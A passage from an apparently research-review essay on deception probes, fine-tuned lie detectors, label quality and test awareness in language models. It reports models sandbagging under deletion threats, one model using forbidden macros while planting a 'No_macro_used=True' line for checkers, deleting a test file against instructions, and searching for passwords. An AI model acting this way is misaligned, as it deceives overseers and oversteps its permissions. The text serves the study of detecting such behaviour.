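| MASK: known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The original probe did worse than guessing on MASK's known facts. In one case, the model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully when asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes of the 737 MAX, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may respond to answers that conflict with an assigned role, even when those answers are true.

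The table favors the new pairs because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. To check this effect, they picked a winner on half of each test set and tried it on the other half. The winner came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences were partly real. When they chose one probe for all ten sets, using separate validation examples, the mean AUROC was 0.721. A better general-purpose instruction therefore closed less than a third of the gap between 0.689 and 0.797.

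The drop from Apollo Research's results also has more than one possible cause. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while Natarajan and colleagues used a much smaller Gemma model. Both groups tested sandbagging, and the AUROC fell from over 0.96 to 0.518. They used the same instruction pair, so much of that difference must come from the models, their answers or other details of the setup.

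### Whether the old facts were the problem

Probe performance depended much more on the choice of instructions than on the choice of facts, so the 2023 statements are probably not the main problem, even though they have little to do with strategic deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 71.0% and 4.5%.

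These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The instructions covered many kinds of deception and many ways of asking for honesty, while all 12 collections of text consisted of factual statements. A collection of business emails or computer code might have made more difference. The analysis also used validation examples from only three of the ten test sets. Still, it suggests that replacing or adding to the instructions would help more than replacing one list of facts with another.

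Natarajan and colleagues took their kinds of deception from a 1991 book on human performance, and this older list helped them broaden a definition from 2023. Several of the 16 kinds seemed redundant for the model, since their probes gave very similar scores. Evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies formed one such group.

Researchers knew some of the ways the data was narrow before Apollo Research reused it. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's statements misclassified negated versions of them. Another 2024 analysis found that classifiers based on the 2023 instruction pairs mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Natarajan and colleagues saw a similar problem in their own tests, where the original probe often flagged harmless fiction. Researchers still reused the data after these warnings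 were published, but later teams could learn from them what to check.

The test scenarios may also be narrow in that many of them are recognizable as tests. Nguyen and colleagues applied their test-awareness probe to four deception datasets of the kind Apollo Research used. It classified 37% of the AI Liar prompts as tests, 81% of the role-playing prompts, 94% of the sandbagging prompts and all of the insider-trading prompts. Scripted conversations with deceptive actions also tended to look more like tests than honest ones did. A deception probe could therefore score well on these datasets partly by detecting signs of a test.

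These percentages are uncertain because the test-awareness probe may have been reacting to formatting. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, both the standard and the corrected probes classified every prompt from two sets of harmful requests as real use. Those prompts differ from the long deception scenarios, but the contrasting results are a reason not to treat either probe as a measure of whether safety tests look realistic.

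### Fresh lies from the tested models

If outdated examples caused the poor results, using lies written by the models under study should improve them. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, using about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the other two were in its fellowship programme.

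They first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer. Then they asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one of the 12 settings, the model had to solve a chess problem after being told its operators would delete it if it played too well. In others, it had an incentive to agree with a user's mistake or to explain away an answer it had copied from a hint.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether the model had lied, rather than fitting a probe to activations. They trained on half of the lie types. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, which was barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 training examples.

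Detectors transferred between kinds of lies that were similar on the surface. Training on a model's false denials that it could draw pictures from text characters helped to detect deliberate mistakes at chess, and both involve a claimed lack of ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never identified sandbagging.

The age of the examples can't explain this failure, because the lies were new and came from the right models, even though some of the scenarios came from MASK. The problem resembles the one with the Apollo Research instructions. A detector learns the kinds of deception in its training data, regardless of the data's age. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that probes on activations might do better than fine-tuned models, but the results from Natarajan and colleagues give little reason to expect a large difference.

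### When the labels themselves are in doubt

New labels were also hard to get right. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled many examples by simple rules, such as counting an answer as a lie if it changed to match a user's opinion. But answers sometimes change at random, and the rule counted random changes toward the user's opinion as lies. The researchers then had GPT-5 review the labels with access to the conversations and the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. For one form of flattery, in which a model judges text differently after being told that it wrote the text, 46% changed.

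GPT-5's labels have limits too. Hopkins and colleagues compared them with one person's judgements on ten or fewer examples in each of seven categories, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%. They find it "difficult to trust even our best labels".

Random labeling errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap between trained and untrained lie types. As explained in the section on how datasets age, random errors in 10% of the test labels would limit even a perfect detector to an AUROC of about 0.90, and the loss is proportional to the error rate. An AUROC of 0.95 on the trained types therefore means that at most about 5% of their labels have random errors. For random errors to lower a perfect detector's AUROC to 0.75 on the untrained types, 25% of their labels would have to be wrong even after the review.

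A detector can learn consistent labelling mistakes. For example, a model that plays a company spokesperson and blames a product recall on packaging may be lying or just playing its part. If the labels call all such answers lies, a detector can score well by recognising the role rather than the lie. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that categories based on human ideas about deception may not match anything the models represent. A larger or newer label set would not remove that doubt.

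As an alternative that needed no training set, Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, whether the conversations contained lies. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. However, Qwen3-235B could read the instructions that put the tested model under pressure, and in some settings these explicitly told that model to lie. The result may not carry over to deception that leaves no evidence in the text.

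### What open-ended searches have found

Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, are among the best places to look for concepts existing lists have missed. Anthropic's cards describe searches of activations as well as tests of behaviour, but they cover only Anthropic's models. Other developers may have found things they haven't published.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, compared an early version of the model with the final one. The team trained an SAE on a middle layer and looked for the features whose activations increased most during the later stages of training. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" increased the most on a set of scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text also increased.

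These features affected how safely Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved. With its activations unchanged, the model did nothing harmful in 100 of the tempting scenarios, and it often wrote that it was probably being tested. When the team suppressed features and directions related to test awareness, some of them raised the rate of harmful actions to as much as 8 or 9%. Suppressing random features produced no harmful actions.

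But the team already knew about test awareness from the model's own answers, so the search widened a known concept rather than finding a new one. It helped show what the concept consisted of inside the model. Someone making a label set would naturally contrast prompts that do and don't mention a test, and might not think to include invented names or text that looks machine-written. Anthropic then combined the two approaches by suppressing both SAE features and directions from simple pairs such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

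The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to showing that a list of concepts left something out. To monitor the model during training, Anthropic started from a list that included reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, test awareness and distress. An automated system wrote contrasting examples for each concept and used them to find matching SAE features. The team then added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts, so they evidently did not expect the original list to be complete.

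They also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe in words what another model's activations contain. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to avoid macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added an unused line of code, "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer described this line as a signal to "potential checkers", although the model had written nothing about being checked. In another task, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any. About 10% of the verbalizer's descriptions in that transcript referred to a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned.

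Anthropic found no SAE feature for this hidden awareness of a grader, and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn one. A concept list taken from the SAE's features, like the one in AxBench, would not have included it. The finding has weaknesses, because verbalizers can produce false details and the team didn't test whether the awareness affected the model's behavior. The instructions for the second task also mentioned a reward, so a person could have guessed that grading was worth looking for.

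Labels for a related concept did not help much either. Anthropic built a test-awareness probe from prompts that did or didn't describe a situation as a test. The probe's scores were noisy and only weakly related to the verbalizer's output. Either method could be at fault, but examples that explicitly describe a test may be a poor guide to cases where a model infers from small clues that it is being tested.

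By September 2026, awareness of graders had gone from a curiosity in a few transcripts to a regular topic within five months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on cases where the model mentions a grader during training, and another on possible blind spots in the company's automated tests of behaviour.

Open-ended searches can also reveal that an old concept matters in an unexpected place, which Peng and colleagues describe as a familiar concept with an unknown role. They cite a study that used SAEs to examine the human ratings developers use to train chat models and found that raters often preferred toxic answers. Toxicity had been on researchers' lists for years, but testing finished models against those lists would not have revealed that some of the training data rewarded it.

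None of these cases shows that old labels kept an important concept from being studied. Test awareness and toxicity were already on the lists, and awareness of graders is closely related to test awareness. The political features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found with a crosscoder may be the strongest examples of concepts absent from the lists, but nothing suggests that existing labels had discouraged anyone from studying politics. The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a concept that everyone has overlooked will not appear in a system card.

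### Cheap labels and visible incidents

Defenders of old labels can reply that these datasets are only a starting point, which is a good answer to the fear that missing labels block research. Since 16 pairs of prompts are enough for a new probe, and automated systems can write more, a researcher with a new concern is not limited to what others have labelled. Labels that are easy to make also weaken the case for reuse, as they did with AxBench. But old labels have an advantage over a new set of 16 pairs, because other people have already found some of their faults, as had happened with the deception data by 2024.

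A second reply is that researchers choose topics based on what models do, not on which datasets exist. They began studying test awareness after models started commenting on tests. Anthropic's study of destructive actions in Mythos Preview began with cases from its own employees' use of the model, including deleted files and searches for passwords. By September 2026, the company had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Incidents like these probably influence safety research more than the available labels do.

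However, incidents also bias which concepts are studied, because they draw attention to what people can see. In Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some sign of test awareness, and in most of these the model did not mention it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 spoke about being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest. But a model that recognised tests just as well and never said so would have caused no incident, and researchers would have needed a label set or an open-ended search to notice.
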